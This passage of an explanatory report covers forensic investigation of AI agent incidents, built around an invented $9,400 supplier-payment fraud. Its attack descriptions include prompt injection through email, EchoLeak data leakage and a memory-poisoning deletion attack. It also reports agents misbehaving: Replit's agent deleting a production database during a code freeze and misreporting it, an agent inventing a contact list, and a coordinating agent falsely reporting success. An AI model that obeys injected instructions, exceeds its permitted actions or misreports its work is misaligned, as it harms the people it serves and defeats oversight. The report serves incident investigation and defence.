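# Investigating incidents in AI agent systems: finding the cause and deciding responsibility

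## What an investigation has to establish

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, search mailboxes and pay bills, sometimes with several agents on one task. When such a system deletes a database or sends money to the wrong account, someone has to work out what happened, what caused it and who is responsible. Investigators draw on accident investigation, digital forensics and law, and their workload is growing. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 199 they judged fit for rebuilding, 63 dated from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026.

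*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, counts any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near misses, while the EU AI Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, such as a death or serious harm to property. The definition affects who investigates. A fraud of a few thousand dollars is an incident under the OECD's definition but probably not a serious one under the Act, so the inquiry falls to the company that lost the money, its bank and perhaps its insurer.

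### The parts of an agent system and the parties behind them

A model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot, for example, send an email. The harness, the software around the model, feeds it context, runs its tool calls and enforces its limits. Some authors call part or all of this software the scaffold. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is done.

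An agent system is one or more agents together with their tools, memory, permissions and surrounding software. The tools may be a browser, a mailbox, a place to run code or a connection to a bank. Memory is text that the harness stores and later gives back to the model, and several agents may share the same memory. Agents can also affect each other through messages, calls from one program to another, or files that one writes and another reads.

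The parts tend to come from different companies. A model provider trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. A framework maker supplies the harness, or the code that connects agents to each other. Tool vendors supply the mailbox or the payment connection. The deployer assembles the parts, sets the permissions and puts the system into use, and a user gives it tasks. The deployer or the user is normally the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Outsiders such as customers, suppliers and attackers can also supply text that an agent reads, even without a contract with anyone else involved.

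A real chain may include several deployers, each building on another's product, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. The user, who knows best what the system is for, may not know about limitations introduced earlier in the chain. The deployer's own diagram may also show the system's boundary in the wrong place. Reid and colleagues note that if a supplier uses an agent to answer its email, a system that looked internal now includes an agent that the deployer does not govern.

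### An invented case: the $9,400 payment

The following case is invented. A company, the deployer, uses four agents to pay its suppliers.

1. A coordinating agent delegates the payment of invoices to the other agents.
2. A reader agent opens an email that contains a hidden instruction: text that a person would not notice on the screen, telling the reader that a supplier has changed banks.
3. The reader agent writes the new bank account to the memory that all four agents share.
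4. A checker agent approves the payment without asking anyone for confirmation, because the deployer has waived checks below $10,000.
5. A payer agent sends $9,400 to the new account, which belongs to a fraudster.
6. The coordinating agent reports to the user that the invoices have gone out successfully.

The email is a prompt injection, which means it contains hidden instructions that an agent reads and then follows as if its principal had given them. Prompt injection has not been the typical source of harm so far. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world damage in Wang and colleagues' collection, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Most reports of prompt injection come from researchers demonstrating it on products. The split is more even for payment and trading agents, though there are only ten incidents to compare. Four came from instructions in untrusted content and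 four from unchecked authority, and the invented case involves both. Wang and colleagues use "unchecked authority" to mean a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit.

### What happened, what caused it, who must answer

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for gathering evidence about agent systems. It argues that current practice conflates three questions: what happened, what caused it, and who is responsible. Each question has its own standard of evidence, and regulators and courts want the answer to the third.

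An investigator establishes what happened by working from the trace, the recorded sequence of the system's messages, tool calls, tool results and memory changes. If the trace of the $9,400 payment is complete and nobody has tampered with it, it will show that the reader agent opened the email, then wrote the account number, and that the money left afterwards. It will not show that the hidden instruction caused the agent to write the number, since the same mailbox might have held an honest-looking letter about a change of bank that led the agent to do so. It also will not show that a confirmation would have stopped the payment, because that depends on whether the person confirming would have phoned the supplier or just clicked "yes".

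In real cases too, investigators can know what an agent did without knowing why. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. But a deletion can come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and Wang and colleagues observe that each has a different fix.

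Finding the cause of an incident does not settle who is responsible for it. Suppose tests show that the reader agent's memory write led to the loss. The agent cannot repay the money, and several parties contributed. The deployer waived the check, the model provider sold a model that follows instructions buried in an email, and the framework maker shipped a shared memory in which a supplier's verified details and a stranger's claim look alike. What each party owes depends on duties, contracts and control, which the causal finding does little to establish. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces such a chain from developer through operator, user, agent and tools to the final action. It finds that no link is obviously responsible and adds that attackers can design attacks to produce this ambiguity.

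Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised that agent), because one can succeed while the other fails. An investigator may identify the agent at fault, then find that it acted through an account several people share, or that it served many users and kept no record of which one it was serving. Other harms result from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, so only the whole set of agents can count as the cause. Even then, a company can have a named owner who answers for the system, if it appointed one beforehand.

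Some organisations deliberately separate the inquiry into cause from the inquiry into responsibility. NASA's (2006) rules for investigating mishaps set the aim of finding what happened, where, when and why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They excluded questions of culpability and legal liability, and barred anyone from using a safety investigation to justify discipline. There is good reason to do this, because people who fear for their jobs tell investigators less. The separation also means that a court cannot simply adopt a safety report's conclusions, since the report's writers were looking for things to repair and did not need to ask who had a duty to repair them.

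### Proximate cause, root cause and contributing factor

An investigation has to distinguish three kinds of cause. The proximate cause is the event that directly produced the harm, in this case the payer agent's transfer. A root cause is an underlying condition that was necessary for the incident and whose removal would prevent similar ones. A contributing factor made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it on its own.

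Investigators often find the part or person that failed, name the immediate cause, and stop. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, warns that the underlying causes then go on producing similar mishaps in the same or related areas. For example, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had thruster failures and propulsion problems on both of its uncrewed test flights, and the crewed mission ran into trouble too. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the earlier investigations ended with a fix or the acceptance of an unexplained anomaly before they had reached even the immediate cause. The later independent inquiry also examined organisational causes, and the first root cause it named was NASA's hands-off management of Boeing.

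In the purchasing case, blocking the fraudster's account would deal with the proximate cause, but next month's email would give a different account number. Better candidates for a root cause are the waiver of confirmation below $10,000 and the permission for any agent to write bank details that the payer agent then uses unverified. Removing either would probably have stopped this payment and others like it, so there is no need to choose between them. For the waiver, this assumes that confirmation would have been a real check. The coordinating agent's positive report is a contributing factor. It came too late to cause the transfer, but it delayed the company's response while the bank might still have been able to recall the money.

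Not everyone uses "root cause" the same way, which matters when reading statistics. Wang and colleagues assign every incident a "root cause", but where a report gives several, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision, which is nearer to a proximate cause. For example, they label the deletion of a wrong database "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. Their counts are therefore good evidence of how agents go wrong but weak evidence of why a company had not prevented it. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When a second model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause in 55.

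### Three groups of incident factors

To search for causes in an orderly way, an investigator needs a list of places to look. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers one, modelled on the methods aviation uses to analyse human error.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding. One example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might together have caused the flattery.

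Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular deployment. For example, a customer-service agent may normally look up a customer's orders before giving advice, but give generic advice whenever a request limit blocks its access to the order history.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website makes an error of decision if it builds its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one is available. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe visible behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do. These errors are the most direct causes of an incident, but they arise from the system and its context, so an inquiry that stops at "the agent misread the email" is incomplete.

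EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined a system factor, a contextual factor and a cognitive error. Researchers found it, and Microsoft then repaired it. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The system factor was that the software filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that the assistant could read. Ezell and colleagues could not determine the cognitive error from public information. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized the commands as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators might be able to tell which happened from activity logs and the model's reasoning text.

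The causes of the $9,400 payment can be sorted in much the same way: an unguarded shared memory, a poisoned email, and a reader agent that mistook a stranger's text for an order. The waiver is harder to place. It is a deployment setting, so it could go under context, but it exists because a manager decided that small payments were not worth checking. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues draw on has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, which their own three groups lack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for agents, argues for tracing causes back to decisions like the manager's, as aviation investigators almost always do.

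### Why agents are harder to investigate than ordinary software

An engineer can usually reproduce an ordinary software fault. Wang and colleagues cite a tool called CVE-Genie that reproduced 428 of 841 published software vulnerabilities. Once such an exploit works, it does not depend on a model's choice, whereas an agent's next step does, and that choice can differ from run to run. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident with the suspected hazard in place, current models wiped the data in only about half the sessions, so one rerun that ends well proves very little. The model may also have changed since the incident. Sardianos and colleagues warn that providers of closed models can alter a version without notice, and then nobody outside the provider can rerun the incident on the model that was involved.

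Influence is hard to trace because it travels through text. Conventional forensics uses the operating system's records, which show which program opened a file or started another program. For the purchasing system, those records would show the reader agent opening a message and later writing to memory, both of which it does routinely. They would not show which sentence changed the agent's behavior, and in principle any word in the model's input could have affected what it did next.

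Agents can mislead each other through a shared file, without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans kept telling them it didn't exist. An investigator with only a log of messages would have missed the file's role.

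The agents' own accounts do not supply the missing information. Replit's agent misreported what it had done, and the coordinating agent in the invented case reports success. Sardianos and colleagues treat an agent's explanation of its own behavior as something else to be explained, and do not count it as evidence of what happened.

Finally, no single party holds all the evidence. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can no longer see the supply chain, often just past its contract partners. For the $9,400 payment, the deployer has its settings and whatever its harness logged. The model provider may have the exact inputs and outputs of each model call, if it has not deleted them. The email vendor has the original message, and the bank knows who opened the account. The investigation can stall even if none of them is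 hiding anything. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also left evidence at two companies, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI's evaluations.

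## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

After money has gone to the wrong account, a company cannot go back and record the memory write that sent it there. Forensic readiness means arranging before an incident for usable evidence to exist afterwards. In HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, the deployer starts by publishing a signed "readiness profile" before the system goes into use. The profile lists which channels the deployer records, which it knows it does not record, what it will keep for a replay, and for how long. If the record of memory writes is missing after the $9,400 payment, an investigator can check the profile to see whether the deployer lost the record or never undertook to keep one. The profile also limits how strong a finding the investigator may later report.

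### What to record

HANSARD puts a recorder at each of five points that an agent has to pass through to have any effect. In the purchasing system, they would capture the following:

1. Model call: the text that went into a model and the text that came out. The reader agent's entry contains the email with its hidden instruction.
2. Tool call: the payer agent's transfer request, with the amount and the account number, and the bank's reply.
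3. Message between agents: the checker agent's approval, as the payer agent received it.
4. Memory write: the new bank account, the agent that wrote it, and a label for the source of the information.
5. Delegation: the coordinating agent's handover of the invoices, with the authority it passed on.

Existing logs tend to record less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that checked existing agent logs against rules and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system broke the rule, however many events the log holds. Without an approval field, for example, an investigator could not tell whether the checker agent used the waiver below $10,000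 or skipped a check that still applied.

Evidence can also disappear inside the harness. To save space, a harness may summarise a long working text (compaction) or merge old memory entries (consolidation), and after an error it may restore an earlier state (rollback). In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In the purchasing system, "an email states that the supplier has changed banks" could become "the supplier has a new account", and a log of tool calls would not show when the change happened. HANSARD has no separate capture point for compaction or rollback, but an investigator could find some of the changes they make by comparing successive model calls.

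Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose a record for every transfer of information into, within and out of the harness. They tested it on 120 runs in which they had planted a fault. A backward search through the full records found the exact step where the fault began in 98% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only the tool calls. Without the links from each piece of text to its source, the figure fell to 48%. The planted faults were kinds that the record format was built to catch, so the results are better evidence of which fields matter than of how often an investigator would succeed on a real incident.

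### Why the recorder must lie outside the agents' reach

An agent with permission to write files may also be able to edit a log file, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it do so. Even without an attacker, an agent can misreport what it did, as the coordinating agent does. Ordinary program code should therefore write each entry as the action passes through it, into storage that no agent can change. In HANSARD, the recorders also sign their entries with keys held in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine.

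The same code has to label where each piece of text came from. If the harness accepted labels found in the text itself, an attacker could relabel the email by writing "source: verified supplier record" in it. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, one planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to tie each tool result to the call that produced it, so that the email keeps the label "email" even if its text contains a different one.

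Researchers disagree about how far to trust the people who run the log. Shah and Kathrotia's design does not cover a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the storage. Sardianos and colleagues include a dishonest recorder among their adversaries. This fits the purchasing case better, because the company that waived the check also keeps the log and might not want an insurer to see the waiver. They concede that no design can defeat such a recorder within one organisation. A design can only make the falsified log conflict with records held elsewhere, such as the bank's.

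### Chaining, numbering and publishing the entries

The protection rests on hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different string. In practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that works in four steps:

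1. It gives each new entry the next number in sequence.
2. It writes the hash of the previous entry into the new one, then computes the new entry's own hash. Each entry thereby depends on all the earlier ones.
3. After a batch of, say, 100 entries, it hashes the entries' hashes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This is the batch's Merkle root, M.
4. It combines this root with the value from the batch before, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. It then publishes Rₜ somewhere the company cannot later change it.

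The company can prove that one entry belongs to a published batch of 100 without revealing the other 99. It needs to show only that entry, about seven hashes and the previous batch's published value. HANSARD uses the same elements, but each capture point keeps its own numbering and chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They put the cost for 100,000 events in batches of 100 at $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone to trust. If the deployer, its bank and its insurer can name a timestamping service in their contracts, using that service may be simpler and cheaper. HANSARD uses a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed.

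### A deleted entry in the payment log

Suppose the recorder for memory writes holds these three entries, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| No. | Memory write | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Reader agent: invoice amount, $9,400 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 42 | Reader agent: supplier's new bank account | a93f | 5d20 |
| 43 | Reader agent: invoice ready for checking | 5d20 | e816 |

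If each log entry is numbered and stores the hash of the entry before it, deleting entry 42 leaves a jump in the numbers from 41 to 43. It also leaves a mismatch, because the hash stored in entry 43 is 5d20 and the hash of entry 41 is a93f. Either sign is enough to show that an entry is missing. If a backup copy of entry 42 turns up, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with 5d20 to confirm that it is the original.

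A more careful culprit would renumber entry 43 as 42 and change its link to a93f. But this changes the entry's content, so its own hash is no longer e816, and the culprit has to recompute every later entry too. Someone who controls the storage and the signing keys can do that, and the resulting log will be internally consistent. The change can then be detected only by comparing the altered batch's root with the published one, which will be different. This works only if the recorder published the root before the culprit altered the log. With batches of 100 entries and one event per second, the culprit has up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before the batch's root is published.

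Bindschaedler and colleagues tested deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed all but the deletion of the last entry, which it missed because no later entry referred back to it. Adding the batch roots exposed that one too. Someone can also deceive by keeping two versions of the log and showing each to a different party. Each version can be valid on its own, so only comparison with the published values revealed the deception.

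All of this proves integrity, meaning that nobody has altered what the recorder wrote. Completeness, meaning that nothing is missing, is harder to prove. Suppose the reader agent had changed the shared memory through a file path that the recorder did not cover. The write that added the new bank account would never have received a sequence number, so the recorded entries would show no gap and every hash would match. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. Sardianos and colleagues claim that sequence numbers can prove it for a recorded channel, but that holds only if every event on the channel gets its number before anyone can drop it.

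An investigator can still look for contradictions between channels. The payer agent's model call would show the new account number as text retrieved from memory, but no recorded memory write would contain it, so something must have written it by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders could verify that the gateway is running the published software. They have not built this setup, and it would not reveal a route that avoids the gateway.

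An intact log can still contain false entries. Once an intruder controls the recording machine, they can add false entries, and the chain will preserve them just as it preserves true ones.

### What a later replay needs

Investigators may want to rerun the incident with one element changed, for example without the email. To allow this, HANSARD stores what Sardianos and colleagues call a determinism capsule, which contains the model version, the random seed, the sampling settings and every tool response. Sampling settings control how a model picks among likely next words, and the seed fixes the random part of that choice. The rerun uses the stored tool responses instead of the real mailbox and bank, because these may respond differently by then and the rerun should not send another $9,400. Ezell and colleagues also recommend that developers keep the state of each tool before, during and after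 the agent used it, and be ready to give investigators the scaffolding code.

A record of the complete input to a model may not be enough, because a server can save computation by keeping the model's internal working state, called the KV cache, from earlier in a session. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the harness had abandoned a line of work and removed it from the text. The leftover state still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. They therefore record which cache the server was using, or note that the server does not expose this information. A deployer that rents a commercial model may only be able to do the latter.

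### Tying an action to an authorised principal

When the payer agent sends the money, the bank may see only a key, a secret string that the company's software sends with each request. If all four agents share that key, the bank cannot tell from its records whether a request came from the payer agent or the reader agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities.

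One better method is an "on-behalf-of" token, a digital pass that names the user and the agent in separate fields so that the service receiving it can record both. Each time an agent delegates, the new token should allow only actions that the original allowed. For example, the coordinating agent might have authority over all purchasing but give the payer agent only the right to pay approved invoices.

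This works for one step of delegation. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised an action at the third or fourth step. In the purchasing system, the user instructs the coordinating agent, the coordinating agent instructs the payer agent, and the payer agent might hand the transfer to an agent at the bank, which would be the third step.

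Until such a protocol exists, the log has to preserve the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' format, the entry for a delegated action records the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the request in that agent's own log and the limits of the delegated authority. The entry for an approval records the approver's identity, the time and the question the approver saw. For the $9,400 payment, these fields would show that the checker agent approved it and no person did. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how many times the system has used each approval, because an agent that retries after a crash can make the same approved payment twice.

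None of this proves that an agent did what its principal wanted. The reader agent's credentials stayed valid while it followed a stranger's instructions.

### Auditable Agents and Agent-BOM compared

Nian and colleagues start from the questions an auditor must be able to answer: what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context includes failed attempts. A payment of $9,400 looks different if the log also shows that the system had just blocked one of $12,000 to the same account. They define four levels of trustworthiness: no protection, a log that only allows additions, a hash-chained log and a signed log.

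Tests of Aegis suggest that keeping records that can serve as evidence is practical. The program checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. A proposed fallback for missing logs is to put a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text. In tests, the signal identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of the text. After all agent identifiers were removed, however, attribution to agents succeeded only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The deployer has to add the signal as the agents write, so the fallback must be set up in advance.

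*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent-BOM, a graph that organises evidence so that an auditor can search it. The name refers to a bill of materials, the parts list of a product. The graph links the fixed parts of a system, such as models, tools and long-term memory, to the events of a particular run. An auditor starts from a suspicious point, traces backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, and then checks details such as whether a person confirmed the action. In one of four staged attacks, a deletion command disguised as a maintenance rule entered an agent's memory, and in a later session the agent retrieved it and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the two sessions. In the purchasing case, it would connect the email to the transfer through the shared memory.

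Li and colleagues demonstrate Agent-BOM on four attacks but report no error rates. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the collected data, which is the problem that hash chains and outside recorders address. Another weakness is that Agent-BOM treats the model's written reasoning as a link between what an agent read and what it did. HANSARD keeps this reasoning on file but, as with any account an agent gives of itself, draws no causal link from it. That is safer for evidence, and a path through Agent-BOM that depends on the reasoning text is best treated as a hypothesis to test. The two proposals can work together. A deployer could use the five questions to decide what to record and how to protect it, and the graph to search the resulting records.

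The measured overhead is small:

| Source | Component measured | Added time (median) | Size per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia | Hash-chained records of eight kinds of transfer | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds | 524 bytes on average |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recorder with chain, batches and signing | About 48 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| Nian and colleagues | Aegis: content scan, policy check, network trip and signed record | 8.3 milliseconds | Not reported |

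Aegis probably takes longer because of the scan and the network trip, since writing a chained record takes only microseconds. Even 8.3 milliseconds is short compared with a model call, which takes one to 30 seconds. Sardianos and colleagues have published a design without measurements, so the overhead of recording at all five points in a busy system is unknown. Li and colleagues do not report overhead measurements for Agent-BOM either.

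### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, given how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long litigation takes.

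None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted a postponement on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

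Even in 2028, the purchasing system would probably fall outside these articles. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and migration among the high-risk areas, and paying suppliers does not resemble any of them. A company that adapts a system it bought to a high-risk use would have more duties because, as Mills notes, it takes on the obligations of a provider. For most business agents, though, contracts and the deployer's own choices determine which records survive until an investigation.

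### Cost, privacy and secrecy against completeness

Text records rarely take up enough storage to justify leaving them out. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded transfers produces about half a megabyte of audit records, not counting the full texts. For agents that operate a screen, archiving the screenshots of such a run takes hundreds of megabytes or more.

Short retention periods are a more serious obstacle. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the unpaid supplier complains after 45 days, the provider may already have deleted its copy of the reader agent's model call. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, for example when agents can make purchases from a user's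 account. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a session's text for as long as any memory derived from it survives. That rule would help if the false bank details stayed in shared memory for months before the next invoice.

Keeping records for a long time means storing other people's emails and bank details. HANSARD's compromise is to keep the hashes for years and delete the content sooner. A hash cannot restore a deleted email, but it can show that a copy from the email vendor is genuine if the recorder hashed that message separately. Plain hashes are risky for short, guessable items such as account numbers, because an outsider can hash every possible number and compare the results. Keyed hashes, which Shah and Kathrotia suggest for identifiers, prevent this by mixing in a secret key.

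Encryption can limit who reads the content that remains. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so the deployer could open three entries for the bank's investigators and keep the rest closed. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it. Destroying the batch key makes the entries permanently unreadable, but whether this counts as erasure under EU data protection law depends on the circumstances.

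The model's reasoning text is the most contested item to log. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it for investigators. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of the log because it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Without the reasoning text, the log would still show that the reader agent wrote the new account, but the investigator would lose some evidence of whether the agent treated the email as an instruction or as information from a supplier. If the contract allows logging, a deployer could encrypt the reasoning text and delete it sooner than the rest of the log.

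Secrecy can also mean that the provider keeps no records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they store no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. A company that signs one for its purchasing system has to record the model calls in its own harness. Otherwise, the only copy of the email's hidden instruction may be the one in the mailbox.

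## Securing the evidence and reconstructing the sequence of events

Suppose the unpaid supplier phones two days after the $9,400 payment. The company now has to stop further losses and preserve the evidence, and each task can interfere with the other. A sensible order is to stop the harm, save any evidence that will soon be lost, copy the rest, document each step and then build a timeline. Much of this comes from guidance that predates AI agents. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, which the US standards agency published in 2006, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

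### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

The company should start with the narrowest measure that stops the loss. It can ask the bank to recall the transfer, and revoke the key that the payer agent uses to reach the bank. No more money can leave by that route, and the agents' files and working memory stay as they were. Other common repairs destroy evidence:

| Measure | What it can destroy | Gentler alternative |
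|---|---|---|
| Restarting the harness | Working memory, and logs that the start-up routine deletes | Pause the machine and save its memory first |
| Rebuilding a container (the isolated environment a program runs in) | Files that the program saved inside it | Disconnect it from the network and copy its files |
| Deleting the false bank details from shared memory | The entry, its date and the label of its source | Copy the whole memory, then block payments that rely on it |
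| Withdrawing the model | The chance to rerun the incident on the same version | Send new work to another model and ask the provider to keep the old one |

Restarting a system can destroy evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Each time its logger starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. If the purchasing system worked the same way, a restart after the supplier's call would erase the log from the day of the payment. Changing the logger's settings triggers the same deletion, so an engineer who turned on more detailed logging could lose the old logs. NIST warns that turning on logging after an incident can alter evidence and alert an attacker.

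When stopping the harm conflicts with saving evidence, the choice depends on whether the harm is still growing and whether anyone can undo it. If an agent is deleting customer records, cutting the power is justified even though it erases the agent's working memory. In the purchasing case, the company has time to spend an hour copying evidence once the key no longer works. During a live attack, responders may not know what to isolate. SANS, a security training organisation, counts being able to tell which accounts and workloads an intruder controls during the attack as part of being prepared.

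Nobody should question the agents in their original sessions. A new question adds to the transcript and may cause the harness to summarise older text or write to memory. If the investigators want an agent's account, they can ask for it in a copy of the session.

### What to save first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence in AI systems from the shortest-lived to the most stable. They adapted the idea from an older ranking for ordinary computers. Applied to the purchasing system, it looks like this:

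| | Evidence | In the purchasing case | Chance of saving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | The model's internal state as it processed the email | Almost none without preparation |
| 2 | The full text given to the model | Instructions, email and memory entries together | Only if the harness or server logged it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | The transfer request on its way to the bank | Only if a capture was running |
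| 4 | Working memory of the host computer | The harness's current state | Possible, but hard to interpret |
| 5 | Logs of model calls | Each request and response | Good, if logging was on |
| 6 | The document store the system searches | Supplier files | Good, but the contents change |
| 7 | Agent memory and tool-call traces | The false bank details and the transfer call | Good, if the harness keeps them |
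| 8 | Model weights (the trained parameters) | The model behind the reader agent | Easy for the provider only |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The material behind the model's habits | Usually only the developer has it |

By the time the supplier phones, the first three are gone unless someone recorded them. For the rest, the ranking is only a starting point, because a system's settings can change the order. OpenClaw keeps a register of the helper agents that its main agent starts, and by default an entry becomes due for removal 60 minutes after it is created. In the purchasing system, the logs may already be safe in outside storage while the agents are still writing to shared memory. Investigators should then collect the memory first, although it ranks lower. NIST suggests weighing each source's likely value, how soon it will disappear and how much effort it takes to get.

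On the first day, the company should also ask the bank, the email vendor and the model provider in writing to keep their records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from a model provider, so obtaining it may take much longer than the provider's normal retention period.

### Copying and the chain of custody

Copies are useful as evidence only if the company can show that they match the originals. NIST's procedure is to hash the original and the copy, compare the two hashes, lock the original away and examine only the copy. Someone also keeps a log, called the chain of custody, of everyone who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. For the shared memory, this log might show that a named engineer exported 212 entries at 14:20 UTC, computed a hash beginning 9b4e and handed the copy to an outside examiner at 16:05. If it is unclear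 whether the case will end in a legal dispute, NIST's default is to preserve the evidence.

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012) cover these early steps as an international standard. They distinguish collection, which means taking the physical device, from acquisition, which means copying its data. A full copy of a disk also includes data that someone has deleted. The standard has four requirements for handling evidence:

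- Auditability: an outsider can check what the examiner did.
- Repeatability: the same procedure with the same tools gives the same result again.
- Reproducibility: different tools also give that result.
- Justifiability: the examiner can defend each choice.

The standard stops before analysis, and it leaves the admissibility of evidence to each country's law.

Copying a trace can spread the secrets it contains. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. In 16 of them, they found a total of 1,326 records with strings that looked like credentials. The agent had repeated secrets in its messages and put them into commands. Removing the secrets from the original evidence would change its hash, so it is better to revoke the exposed keys, keep the original sealed and make a separate redacted copy for wider use.

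### Where the guidance does not fit agents

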